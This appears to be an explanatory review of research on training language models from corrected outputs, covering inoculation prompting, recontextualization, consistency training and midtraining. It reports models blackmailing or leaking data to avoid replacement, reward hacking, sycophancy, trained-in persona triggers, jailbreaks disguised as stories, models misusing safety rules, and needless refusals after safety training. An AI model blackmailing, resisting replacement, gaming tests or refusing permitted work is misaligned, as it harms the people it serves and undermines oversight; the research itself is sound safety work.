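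Starting the student from an unrelated base model would break the link but cost more. The student would have to be about as capable as the teacher already, or learn from the examples much of what the teacher learned in its earliest training. Redwood Research doesn't know how little computing power the second option could take, and is unsure whether a fifth of the original computing power would be enough to reproduce a base model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

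The student would also be learning from text unlike its own, which has often damaged other abilities, as it did in Fu and colleagues' study. A teacher that resembles the student does the least damage to these abilities, but is also the most likely to pass on hidden traits.

Using a different base model doesn't block every trait either. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how normal-looking text passed a fondness for Catholicism, New York City or Ronald Reagan between model families. The text carried more meaning than a list of numbers, because it answered open-ended questions and its word choices had faint associations with the subject that another model could pick up. Training sometimes transferred a related trait instead. For example, text from a teacher that admired Stalin produced a student that admired Lenin. The suspicious reasoning from GPT-4o-mini had also transferred to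 other models, because any model could learn from its meaning.

Developers who keep the same base model can look for hidden traits after training. Redwood Research suggests questioning the student partway through training, at a point when it may understand what is wrong with an example but hasn't yet learned to lie about it. It advises leaving the most doubtful examples until late in training to make such a point more likely.

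Another approach is to inspect the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) presents weight lens, a method that identifies a hidden trait from the weights of a single trained model. The researchers found that when a student model had learned a preference for an animal from number sequences, an image generator that used the student to interpret its prompts could draw that animal more often. Weight lens found the right trait in nearly every student, including traits that never showed up in the pictures. However, these traits were simple preferences that the researchers had planted, and a slight bias in a model's judgement would probably be harder to recognise.

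## Can the prompt used in training change what is learned?

A developer who trains a model on corrected outputs also has to choose which prompt to pair with them, and that choice can reverse the result. When researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on honest programming answers, the model hacked more if they removed the instruction that had asked for hacks, and less if they kept it. Several methods now use this effect deliberately, either to limit the damage from training on flawed answers or to make training on good ones more effective.

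### Why the same answer can teach different lessons

Fine-tuning on an answer *y* to a request *x*, with an instruction *s* in the prompt, minimises the answer's surprise:

−log *p*θ(*y* | *s*, *x*).

If the model would almost certainly have given the answer shown anyway, surprise is close to zero and training changes little. When there are two possible answers, each example pushes the model towards the one shown with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already assigns to that answer.

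Suppose a model is asked to write a function, and the answer it is trained on cheats by returning the one value that a visible test checks. The comparison below uses invented probabilities to show how training on that answer affects the model under three different prompts.

| Instruction in the training prompt | Probability of the cheating answer | Push towards it | Lesson it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
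| Write a general solution | 1% | 0.99 | Cheat even when told not to |
| None | 10% | 0.90 | Cheat by default |
| Only the visible test matters | 80% | 0.20 | Cheat when the prompt allows it |

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training can make an answer more probable either by making the behaviour more common everywhere or by linking it to something in the prompt. A prompt that permits cheating leaves the model less to learn, but also gives it something to link the cheating to.

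### Asking for the fault during training

In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction to show an unwanted trait, and the prompts used after training leave that instruction out. Two teams introduced the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with Spanish answers in capital letters, and it learned to use both Spanish and capitals. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new requests in English but still often used capitals. After ordinary fine-tuning on another dataset, with half the answers in Spanish and half in French, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the instruction to the Spanish half, the model never used Spanish.

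The team then studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated this spread with three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

The instruction had to describe the fault. Telling the model that its code often contained subtle errors worked on the insecure code, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not. In another test, insecure code appeared only when a request contained a secret trigger. Telling the model that it was malicious when it saw "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger, even though the instruction didn't identify the token. Telling it only that it was malicious worked much less well.

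In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of flawed data. Their controls included instructions unrelated to the fault and a method of asking for good behaviour only at test time.

| Fault in the training data | Result of asking for it in training |
|---|---|
| Code written to pass one visible test | Less hacking with all four instructions than with the test-time method |
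| Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always have high ratings | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Agreement with a user whose solution is always right | Most instructions reduced agreement with wrong solutions |
| Abusive but persuasive Reddit replies | Four of five instructions reduced abuse |

For two of the four instructions in the programming test, training made a small Qwen model better at solving problems, even though every training answer was a hack. The model could still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from those answers. Training with unrelated instructions gave much worse results.

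Small changes in wording could greatly weaken the method. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. In the Reddit test, the instruction that failed asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation API, an automatic filter for abusive text. Instructions to be mean or disrespectful worked. This is only one failed prompt, but it suggests that developers should describe the unwanted behavior in the prompt instead of referring to the filter that detects it.

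Both papers offer evidence that surprise matters. Tan and colleagues taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that made the original model misbehave most usually protected it best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the instructions made the original Qwen model hack, yet they still protected it, so surprise before training can't be the whole explanation. The model may have learned early in training to connect the instructions with hacking, which made later hacks unsurprising.

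Removing a fault doesn't always produce the right behaviour. A model that stops flattering users still has to notice and correct their mistakes. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) rebuilt Wichers and colleagues' mathematics test to prevent shortcuts, and found that inoculated models rarely made real corrections.

Anthropic has nevertheless adopted the method. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its own models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) says the company used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

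### Writing under one prompt and training under another

Inoculation prompting changes how a model learns from bad answers, but it doesn't improve the answers themselves. In reinforcement learning it can make them worse, because a model allowed to cheat tries cheating more often. In 2025, Azarbal and colleagues proposed a form of recontextualization in which the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if it had written them under a prompt that permits it.

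In the earlier example, if the model either cheats or writes a sound solution, the sound solution has a probability of 99% under the prompt that forbids cheating, 90% with no instruction and 20% under the permissive prompt. The push towards it is therefore 0.01, 0.10 and 0.80 respectively. The push is strongest under the permissive prompt, where the model learns to write a sound solution even when cheating is allowed.

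Azarbal and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the stated measure of success but not its purpose. The method doesn't require a better measure, so it would suit a developer whose guardrail has faults they can't find.

However, the answers no longer come from the prompt that accompanies them in training, which may weaken the protection against any bad answers among them. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* observes that general permission to misbehave has worked well in on-policy reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on existing answers has needed quite specific instructions. A likely reason is that permission explains cheating when the model cheated because of it, but a permissive prompt added later may not describe what a model did when it cheated despite a warning.

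Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic fine-tuned a model on recorded hacks after rewriting their prompts to permit hacking. The model still became misaligned, especially when it worked as an agent. A developer with a log of old guardrail failures therefore can't assume that rewriting the prompts will make those failures safe to train on.

### Partial protection in reinforcement learning

Protection against reward hacking itself has been uneven. Khalifa and colleagues added a hint to the prompts for their number puzzle, and two Qwen models cheated in nearly every answer during training. When the team removed the hint, the cheating almost disappeared.

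In the programming task from *Steering RL Training*, some inoculated models rarely hacked afterwards, while others learned to hack almost completely. The most protective instruction told the model that its only aim was to pass the tests and described the loophole. It also reduced programming ability the most.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. These studies measured whether a model goes on hacking, while Anthropic measured whether a model that hacks becomes misaligned in other ways. Inoculation could largely prevent that wider misalignment and still leave a model that cheats on programming tests.

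### The training prompt as a trigger

If training links a fault to an instruction, the instruction may bring the fault back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Each of the 90 questions included an instruction to answer in an unusual format. When the researchers included the same instruction and asked the model its name, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

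They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1% of answers. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked, far higher than if the researchers had never used inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back, so the trigger depended on wording as well as meaning. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar instructions triggered the persona, which makes the size of the problem hard to predict.

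An instruction used in training can later trigger misaligned answers, but this effect can be weaker when the model trains on its own answers. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for them. When the test prompt included the same instruction, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on a Qwen model's answers, but only 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Training on its own answers helped Qwen3-32B little.

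Including the chain of thought in the training data also helped. A DeepSeek model gave 18.4% misaligned answers after training on answers written without reasoning. The figure was 6.3% when the model that wrote the answers reasoned first but the team deleted the reasoning, and 3.1% when the team kept it. The reasoning often includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives the trained model a harmless reason for giving one.

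### What any fixed prompt does

Some of inoculation's apparent success is unrelated to asking for the fault. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) describes seven sets of experiments that also tested irrelevant statements in the training prompt, such as a fact about honey. These sometimes suppressed an unwanted trait about as well as a real inoculation prompt. A model can link everything it learns to any text that appears in every training example, and then show less of it when that text is missing.

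Inoculation can also suppress traits the developer wants. In one test, the team trained a model to answer in French and inoculated it against a playful tone. A fixed instruction suppressed both traits. When the team used thousands of rewordings of the instruction instead, the French largely returned and the playfulness rose only slightly. In most of the other experiments, though, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait.

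The effect wasn't universal, since irrelevant prompts strengthened both traits in the test with Spanish and capital letters. Riché and Warncke still think inoculation mainly works as intended when it works well. They recommend comparing it with an irrelevant prompt, because comparing it with no prompt makes it look more effective than it is.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for why some of what a model learns applies only under the training prompt, while some carries over to other prompts. They suggest that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. In their account, training under a prompt close to that default changes the default character, while training under a more distant prompt changes only a character specific to that prompt.

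To test this, they trained 120 models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under 15 prompts. They measured how narrowly each lesson had spread:

Δ = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under other prompts).

Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default. The two measures correlated at 0.72 in a Qwen model and 0.59 in a Llama model. What the model learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" generalized widely.

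Earlier training can also change the result. The team first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to do so under other prompts. The average gap Δ for those prompts was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. Training under an unusual prompt may therefore fail to confine a fault to that prompt if the model has already started to learn it as default behaviour.

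### Attempts to repair the method

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, use a small set of clean examples to show the model how to behave without the inoculation prompt. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, puts the clean examples under varied ordinary prompts and all other examples under the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the team repeated them until they made up 25% of training.

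Across six pairs of traits, the models showed less of the unwanted trait and more of the wanted one than with plain inoculation. Repeating the 5% of clean examples worked about as well as having 25% or 50% clean examples without repetition. Sorting errors that put flawed answers under ordinary prompts made the fault much more common, but those that put clean answers under the inoculation prompt did little harm.

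The original instruction still worked as a trigger. Replacing some of the flawed answers under it with clean ones weakened the trigger roughly in proportion, so replacing half removed about half the effect.

A second repair uses weights instead of an instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA adapter that produces only the unwanted trait. They freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the real data, then remove the first. Training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn the trait because the first already supplies it.

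The frozen correction can work even when no instruction draws out the fault. In one test, the training answers were in French but written in a cipher that the model couldn't produce when asked. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher, while the frozen correction let it learn French without reliably learning the cipher. Across nine tests, the basic version of the method suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting and left fewer unexpected triggers, but it preserved less of the wanted traits. The results were too uncertain to say how much better it was overall.

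Africa and Holmes write the instruction as a new token that users can't type. They add the token to the model's vocabulary, train it to represent the fault using about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers, and use it as the inoculation prompt. They delete the token before anyone uses the model.

In the main tests, when a user typed the English instruction, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned after stratified inoculation, compared with at most 8% with the invented word. In a programming test under ordinary prompts, a Qwen model wrote code that passed only the visible tests in 4.9% of answers after stratified inoculation and 4.4% with the invented word. When users typed the instruction or something close to it, the rates were 75.6% and 29.7%. The original model wrote such code 31.5% of the time when asked, so the invented word had removed the extra risk that training added.

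The invented word did not work on flattery or harassment, and an OLMo model lost part of the trait the researchers wanted to keep. The fault also remains in the model. An attacker with access to the weights could search for text with a similar effect to the missing word, and such a search brought back much of the fault in a Gemma model.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on documents that taught it an invented word for a special mode in which AI systems may misbehave. They then trained it on dangerous advice in that mode. Outside the mode, 21% of its answers to similar questions were harmful, compared with 49% without the method. On broader tests, misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well, and prompts that resembled the training prompt still brought bad behaviour back.

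Other repairs act on the model's behaviour under its usual prompts. Zhao and colleagues add a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to preserve the model's default character. This cut hacking from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2% under every test prompt, and kept the gains in accuracy. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains an inoculated model to answer with the inoculation prompt as it does without it.

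### Choosing a prompt for corrected outputs

Most of these experiments trained models on bad answers, but corrected outputs are mostly good and contain some faults that the guardrail missed. In the earlier filtering example, 882 good answers and 10 bad ones passed. Combining those numbers with the probabilities from the programming example gives the total push in each direction at the start of training.

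| Guardrail's instruction in training | Push towards good answers | Push towards bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept (forbids cheating) | 882 × 0.01 = 8.8 | 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 |
| Removed | 882 × 0.10 = 88 | 10 × 0.90 = 9 |
| Reversed (permits cheating) | 882 × 0.80 = 706 | 10 × 0.20 = 2 |

If the developer keeps the guardrail's instruction in the training prompt, its effect there nearly cancels its effect on the answers, so the model learns almost nothing new. Anything the model does learn may depend on the instruction, so the good behaviour could disappear when the guardrail is removed. Keeping the instruction makes sense if the answers contain something that only the instruction explains, such as reasoning about how to satisfy a filter.

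Removing the instruction from the training prompt gives context distillation, and good answers outweigh bad ones by about ten to one. This is the natural choice if the model will run without the guardrail, because what it learns under an ordinary prompt is likely to generalize. Side effects generalize too, including the vague warnings that Llama 2's safety prompt produced and any mention of a check that no longer exists.

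Reversing it has the best ratio in this calculation, since the permissive prompt makes good answers surprising and missed faults unsurprising. But the push applies only under the prompt used in training, and the model may link its good behaviour to that prompt. It may also learn to ignore what users ask for. A user who wants a quick script for a single input has legitimately allowed the model to skip the general solution, but the model might write the general solution anyway. Training also links any missed faults to permissive instructions, which could then trigger those faults.

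Following Dymkiewicz and colleagues, a developer could put the answers they are most confident about under varied ordinary prompts, and doubtful ones under an instruction that describes the suspected fault. Bad answers do most harm under ordinary prompts, which is a reason to set a strict standard for the first group. Even a strict standard would let through bad answers that the guardrail wrongly scores as good with high confidence. Checking the first group with a second monitor, or by hand, would therefore be a better use of effort than checking the rest.

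*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests telling the model how each answer was evaluated instead of asking for a fault. For corrected outputs, the label might name the filter that approved the answer. The method has had only two small trials. It also tells the model which check applies, and a model that adjusts its behaviour to the check could behave worse when the label describes a weak one.

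## Do trained-in corrections hold in new situations?

Developers can't write a training example for every situation a model will meet, so they need it to learn a rule from the corrections and apply it elsewhere. They can test whether it did by removing the guardrail, checking its outputs with a monitor that wasn't used in training, giving it an unfamiliar kind of task, or comparing its explanations with its behaviour. Most of the evidence is about unfamiliar tasks, and the best of it comes from Anthropic, which compared several kinds of training data on the same tests.

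### Good behaviour with and without good reasons

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from many developers in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reading a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail the employee. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, uses three such tests, in which the AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The team calls them honeypots because each gives the model a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average. Its initial training came before Anthropic published the scenarios, so it could not have recognised them.

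The team tried training the model on good behaviour in similar dilemmas. They had Claude invent the dilemmas, collected the model's responses, and used a judge model to discard those in which the assistant misbehaved. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Claude's ordinary training was even less effective.

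The team then had the model write responses with an ethical instruction in the system prompt, and removed the instruction before training, as in context distillation. The most effective instruction was for the model to oppose deception and argue openly against rules it found unjust, but leave the final decision to people. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

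The assistant always refused to misbehave in both datasets, but it explained its refusals differently. In one response written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged ship propellers has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It mostly discusses the rival's safety record and its own goals, then says it won't sabotage the system. In one written with the instruction, an AI that could falsify performance data lists its ethical obligations, notes that the measure used to judge it is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions.

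A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that the instruction gave the model more to learn than filtering did. If the model resisted the bait 78% of the time in the training dilemmas, as it did in the tests, filtering shifted its distribution by a divergence of only −log 0.78, or about 0.25. The instruction probably moved the responses further from what the model usually writes. Training on the same responses with the explanations removed would help separate this effect from that of the explanations.

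The team uses "reasoning" to mean the explanation that a user can read. It switched off the model's private chain of thought in all of these datasets, so the improvement did not require training on the chain of thought, which some researchers want to preserve as evidence.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Success in scenarios that resemble the training data is weak evidence that a model has learned a general rule. The team's most efficient dataset used a different situation, where a user faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automatic defences affect more than 10% of the network without human approval, because attackers move faster than staff. Claude declines to name a new limit. It asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only actions with small, reversible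 effects.

Training on 3 million tokens of these advice conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of honeypot data, even though the AI in the conversations isn't acting on its own or facing a threat to its existence.

| Training data | Rate of taking the bait |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Filtered responses to similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of responses, written under an ethical instruction | 3% |
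| A larger set written under the instruction | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewrite | about 1% |

The advice came from a correction loop. Claude wrote a scenario based on part of its constitution, improved the user's message, and drafted a reply after being told to follow the constitution. Another copy of Claude then read the reply with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit that part more closely. Most of the benefit disappeared without this final rewrite, but improving the user's message made little difference.

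This is unusually direct evidence that corrected outputs can teach a model much more than the drafts they replace do. It doesn't show which part of the correction mattered, because a rewrite can change a reply's tone, detail and practical advice as well as its reasons. Developers also can't easily predict when they will need the rewrite, since an instruction alone was enough for the honeypot data.

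Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote and refined replies that showed a set of desirable traits, and the team fine-tuned Flash on them. The team then tested Flash in four ways that differed from the training conversations. In one test, Flash played a therapist whose client pushed it to endorse delusions. In another, an auditor model spent five turns trying to make it violate a trait. The other two tested Flash as an agent under pressure to break rules. Fine-tuning improved results on all four tests, mildly to significantly, with little loss of ability.

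Corrections can also generalize too far. In an early version, the DeepMind team wanted Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable by itself, but the model learned to always ask for clarification, even for "What is 1+1?" If the data contain only situations that call for a behaviour, a model can fit the data by always showing that behaviour, and guardrail corrections carry the same risk. Mixing in ordinary training data helped with Flash.

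The team also found that Flash had picked up stylistic habits that didn't show up in its test scores. Many training replies opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing those replies reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of Flash's answers but hardly changed its score on the delusion test. The team now uses a model to search each dataset for overused patterns before training.

### A test kept out of training

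Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader, held-out automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on honeypot data did not improve the results, even though it had reduced how often the model took the bait. The model trained on advice did best overall, although the two datasets had looked equally good on the honeypots.

The team warns that training on data that closely resembles a test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypot data, almost never chose blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from that data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training.

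The same problem affects one of Anthropic's headline results. The company says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of a general improvement, because it was the only other released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios. The perfect scores of later models are stronger evidence.

Even for those models, the honeypots were not completely independent of training, because the team used them to compare many versions of its datasets. It may therefore have favored versions that did well on the honeypots but less well elsewhere. The broader assessment is a better check, but it also covers a limited set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

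They add that most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and that other companies may get different results. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training tasks that encourage it.

### From conversations to actions

The blackmail results exposed a gap in Anthropic's earlier safety training. Most of that training used conversations without tools, and it had worked well for models used mainly for chat. Kutasov and colleagues think that when Claude 4 models worked as agents, they relied on expectations from their initial training, which included many stories about dangerous AI.

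The team took ordinary conversations in which a user made a harmful request and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. Mixing these tasks into training made performance on the honeypots improve faster during reinforcement learning, even though the model never needed the tools and the user's request stayed the same. Apparently, the model had partly associated its safety training with prompts that looked like simple chats.

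Developers can also train directly on agents' work. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 18,749 examples of harmful and harmless agent tasks raised its safety rate at the start of a session from 60.8% to 100% on one test and from 49.1% to 64.5% on another. It also made the model less useful. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that misalignment could still pass to a model through agent data after a filter had removed the harmful actions.

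*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) offers better evidence that an agent can learn a rule. It used reinforcement learning tasks that a model could complete without breaking any restrictions, but where breaking one earned more reward. Models trained to respect the restrictions kept respecting them in new tasks and when the wording changed. When their permissions expanded, they adapted to what was newly allowed, which a habit of refusing would not produce. But models that had learned to break restrictions for reward also did so in new tasks, and violations could become frequent even when few of the training tasks rewarded them.

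### Reading about the rules first

The same corrected answer can fit several rules, and explaining the answers to a model before it sees them can influence which rule it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this by training models on documents about their intended values, after pretraining but before fine-tuning.

In one demonstration, two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordable products, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural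 questions.

The team then applied the method to a more serious problem, models doing harm to avoid being replaced. The documents explained why an AI should accept being replaced, and the fine-tuning used short conversations that followed the same principles. In the tests, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

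| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with chains of thought, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to this result. The combination also worked without chains of thought in the fine-tuning data. However, training on chains of thought caught up with the combination on Qwen3-32B when it used up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples a developer needs. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning both in the same data wasn't enough.

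Kutasov and colleagues found a similar benefit for Claude. Training it on documents about its constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

The DeepMind team had less consistent results. Documents helped on most of its tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which badly damaged the model's abilities.

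OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that made good choices, a second on documents about AI systems that made bad choices, and a third on neither set. All three then had reinforcement learning in subjects such as mathematics and programming, with no safety training.

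On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copy that had read about good choices did best and the copy that had read about bad choices did worst. On most chat tests, these two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On tests of agents, all three had similar average scores. Reading about good choices helped on a blackmail test, but the copy that had read about bad choices did better on a broad test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the model more alert to AI alignment.

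The two teams tested different things, so their results don't directly conflict. OpenAI used documents that described the choices of fictional AI systems. Li and colleagues used documents that explained the model's own principles, followed by examples of good behaviour, and their documents had much less effect without those examples.

Reinforcement learning may also be part of the explanation. When Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small Claude model further reinforcement learning, the versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned than the others. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the models had already learned. The Decoder notes that Li and colleagues did not test their method against reinforcement learning. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut in which agents' safety training survived later training for helpfulness.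 Training for helpfulness is closer to the pressure a commercial model faces.

### Rephrased and hostile requests

A model may refuse a plain request for bomb-making instructions but comply when the user asks for a realistic story about building a bomb. Its refusal of the plain request can then serve as the correction for its response to the story request. Consistency training uses this idea to teach a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains details that should make no difference.

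*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two forms of consistency training. In the simpler one, the model answers a plain request, and the developer fine-tunes it to give the same answer when the request is disguised. This is a type of recontextualization. For jailbreaks, the team used only requests that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised.

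The other form trains the model's internal activity. If *h* is the activity at a given layer and word position, training minimises the average of

‖ *h*θ(disguised request) − *h*_original(plain request) ‖²

over all layers and the positions that the two prompts share at the end. The model never sees a correct answer. It only learns to process the end of the disguised request as the original model processed the end of the plain one.

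On one set of jailbreaks, training on answers reduced the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests included types of jailbreak that had not appeared in training. Averaged over two sets, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on answers and 38.1% after training on internal activity. But the model trained on answers responded to only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 88.3% for the model trained on internal activity. Including examples of harmless requests in the training might have reduced the needless refusals, but the team did not do this.

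The two methods were equally good at reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, but they seem to have worked in different ways. Training a small Gemma model on answers made its answers to the two kinds of prompt more consistent but its internal activity less similar. A model that gives the same answer to both prompts may therefore still process them differently.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) trained models on their own responses instead of fixed answers. The model responds to the altered prompt, and a frozen copy that sees the unaltered prompt scores each token of the response. Across three models, the average rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% after training on fixed answers.

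The team also trained an attacker to write jailbreaks against each model. The attacker succeeded on about 97% of new harmful requests before safety training and about 1% after on-policy training. Training on fixed answers left the two Qwen models more vulnerable. It also reduced an openly released OpenAI model's scores on three tests of general ability to single digits, while on-policy training preserved much more of that ability.

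Han and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn a general rule from particular warnings. For example, a parent might ask for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The frozen copy received a prompt saying that children under two shouldn't eat them uncut, and the student had to learn to give the warning without that prompt. The test questions came from different areas of safety, so remembering the training warnings wouldn't have helped. On-policy training did better than training on fixed answers in two of three models and equally well in the third. The students seem to have learned to check for hazards using information they already had.

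The models still learned the behavior imperfectly. The frozen copy had instructions to answer the question and include the warning, but in the paper's example, the trained model refuses to give a recipe. A Llama model also did worse than before on similar questions that involved no hazard.

Consistency training can spread good behaviour to more situations but can't create it. If the model gives a bad answer to the plain request, training will make it give that answer more consistently. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by selecting cases where the model's answer to the plain request was safe, so their method still depends on a filter.

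### Do the stated reasons predict behaviour?

After training on advice, Claude Sonnet 4 explained its decisions in the blackmail test very differently. Before, it called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and went ahead, saying its goal was too important. Afterwards, it considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted that the company's leaders had the right to replace it. The new explanation matches the new behaviour in this test, but it might not predict how the model behaves in other situations.

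Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues shows why. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Honesty and respect for human oversight would not explain this difference, since they are reasons to behave well whatever the AI is called. The team suggests that the safety training had become tied to the character of Claude, so the model behaved less well when playing someone else.

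Later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, still had a related gap. They answered differently when the team asked what Claude believes than when it asked "what do you think?"

Some evidence links learning a rule's content to following it. Among Claude models trained on different collections of constitutional documents, those that could recall more of the constitution also blackmailed less often. However, the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved both recall and behavior without one causing the other. In the DeepMind team's experiments, early versions of Gemini could state the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

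A model can also misuse a rule it knows. Li and colleagues found that some models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful actions. The Decoder describes models that treated their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. Li and colleagues compared documents that only stated five rules with two longer versions, one explaining the reasons for the rules and one dividing them into more detailed rules.

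| Documents | Misuse of rules, Qwen2.5-32B | Misuse of rules, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more detail | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Including reasons reduced misuse most, although both longer versions improved behaviour in general. This supports the companies' move towards explaining their principles, but it doesn't show that the model's explanation controls its action. In these experiments, researchers never edited the model's reasons partway through an answer or asked it to predict its behaviour in a new case.

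### When the prompt returns or nobody is watching

The trained models in these comparisons ran without the instructions used to produce their training data. But a developer may train a safety prompt into a model and also keep a guardrail that adds the same prompt to suspicious conversations. The model would then receive an instruction it has already learned.

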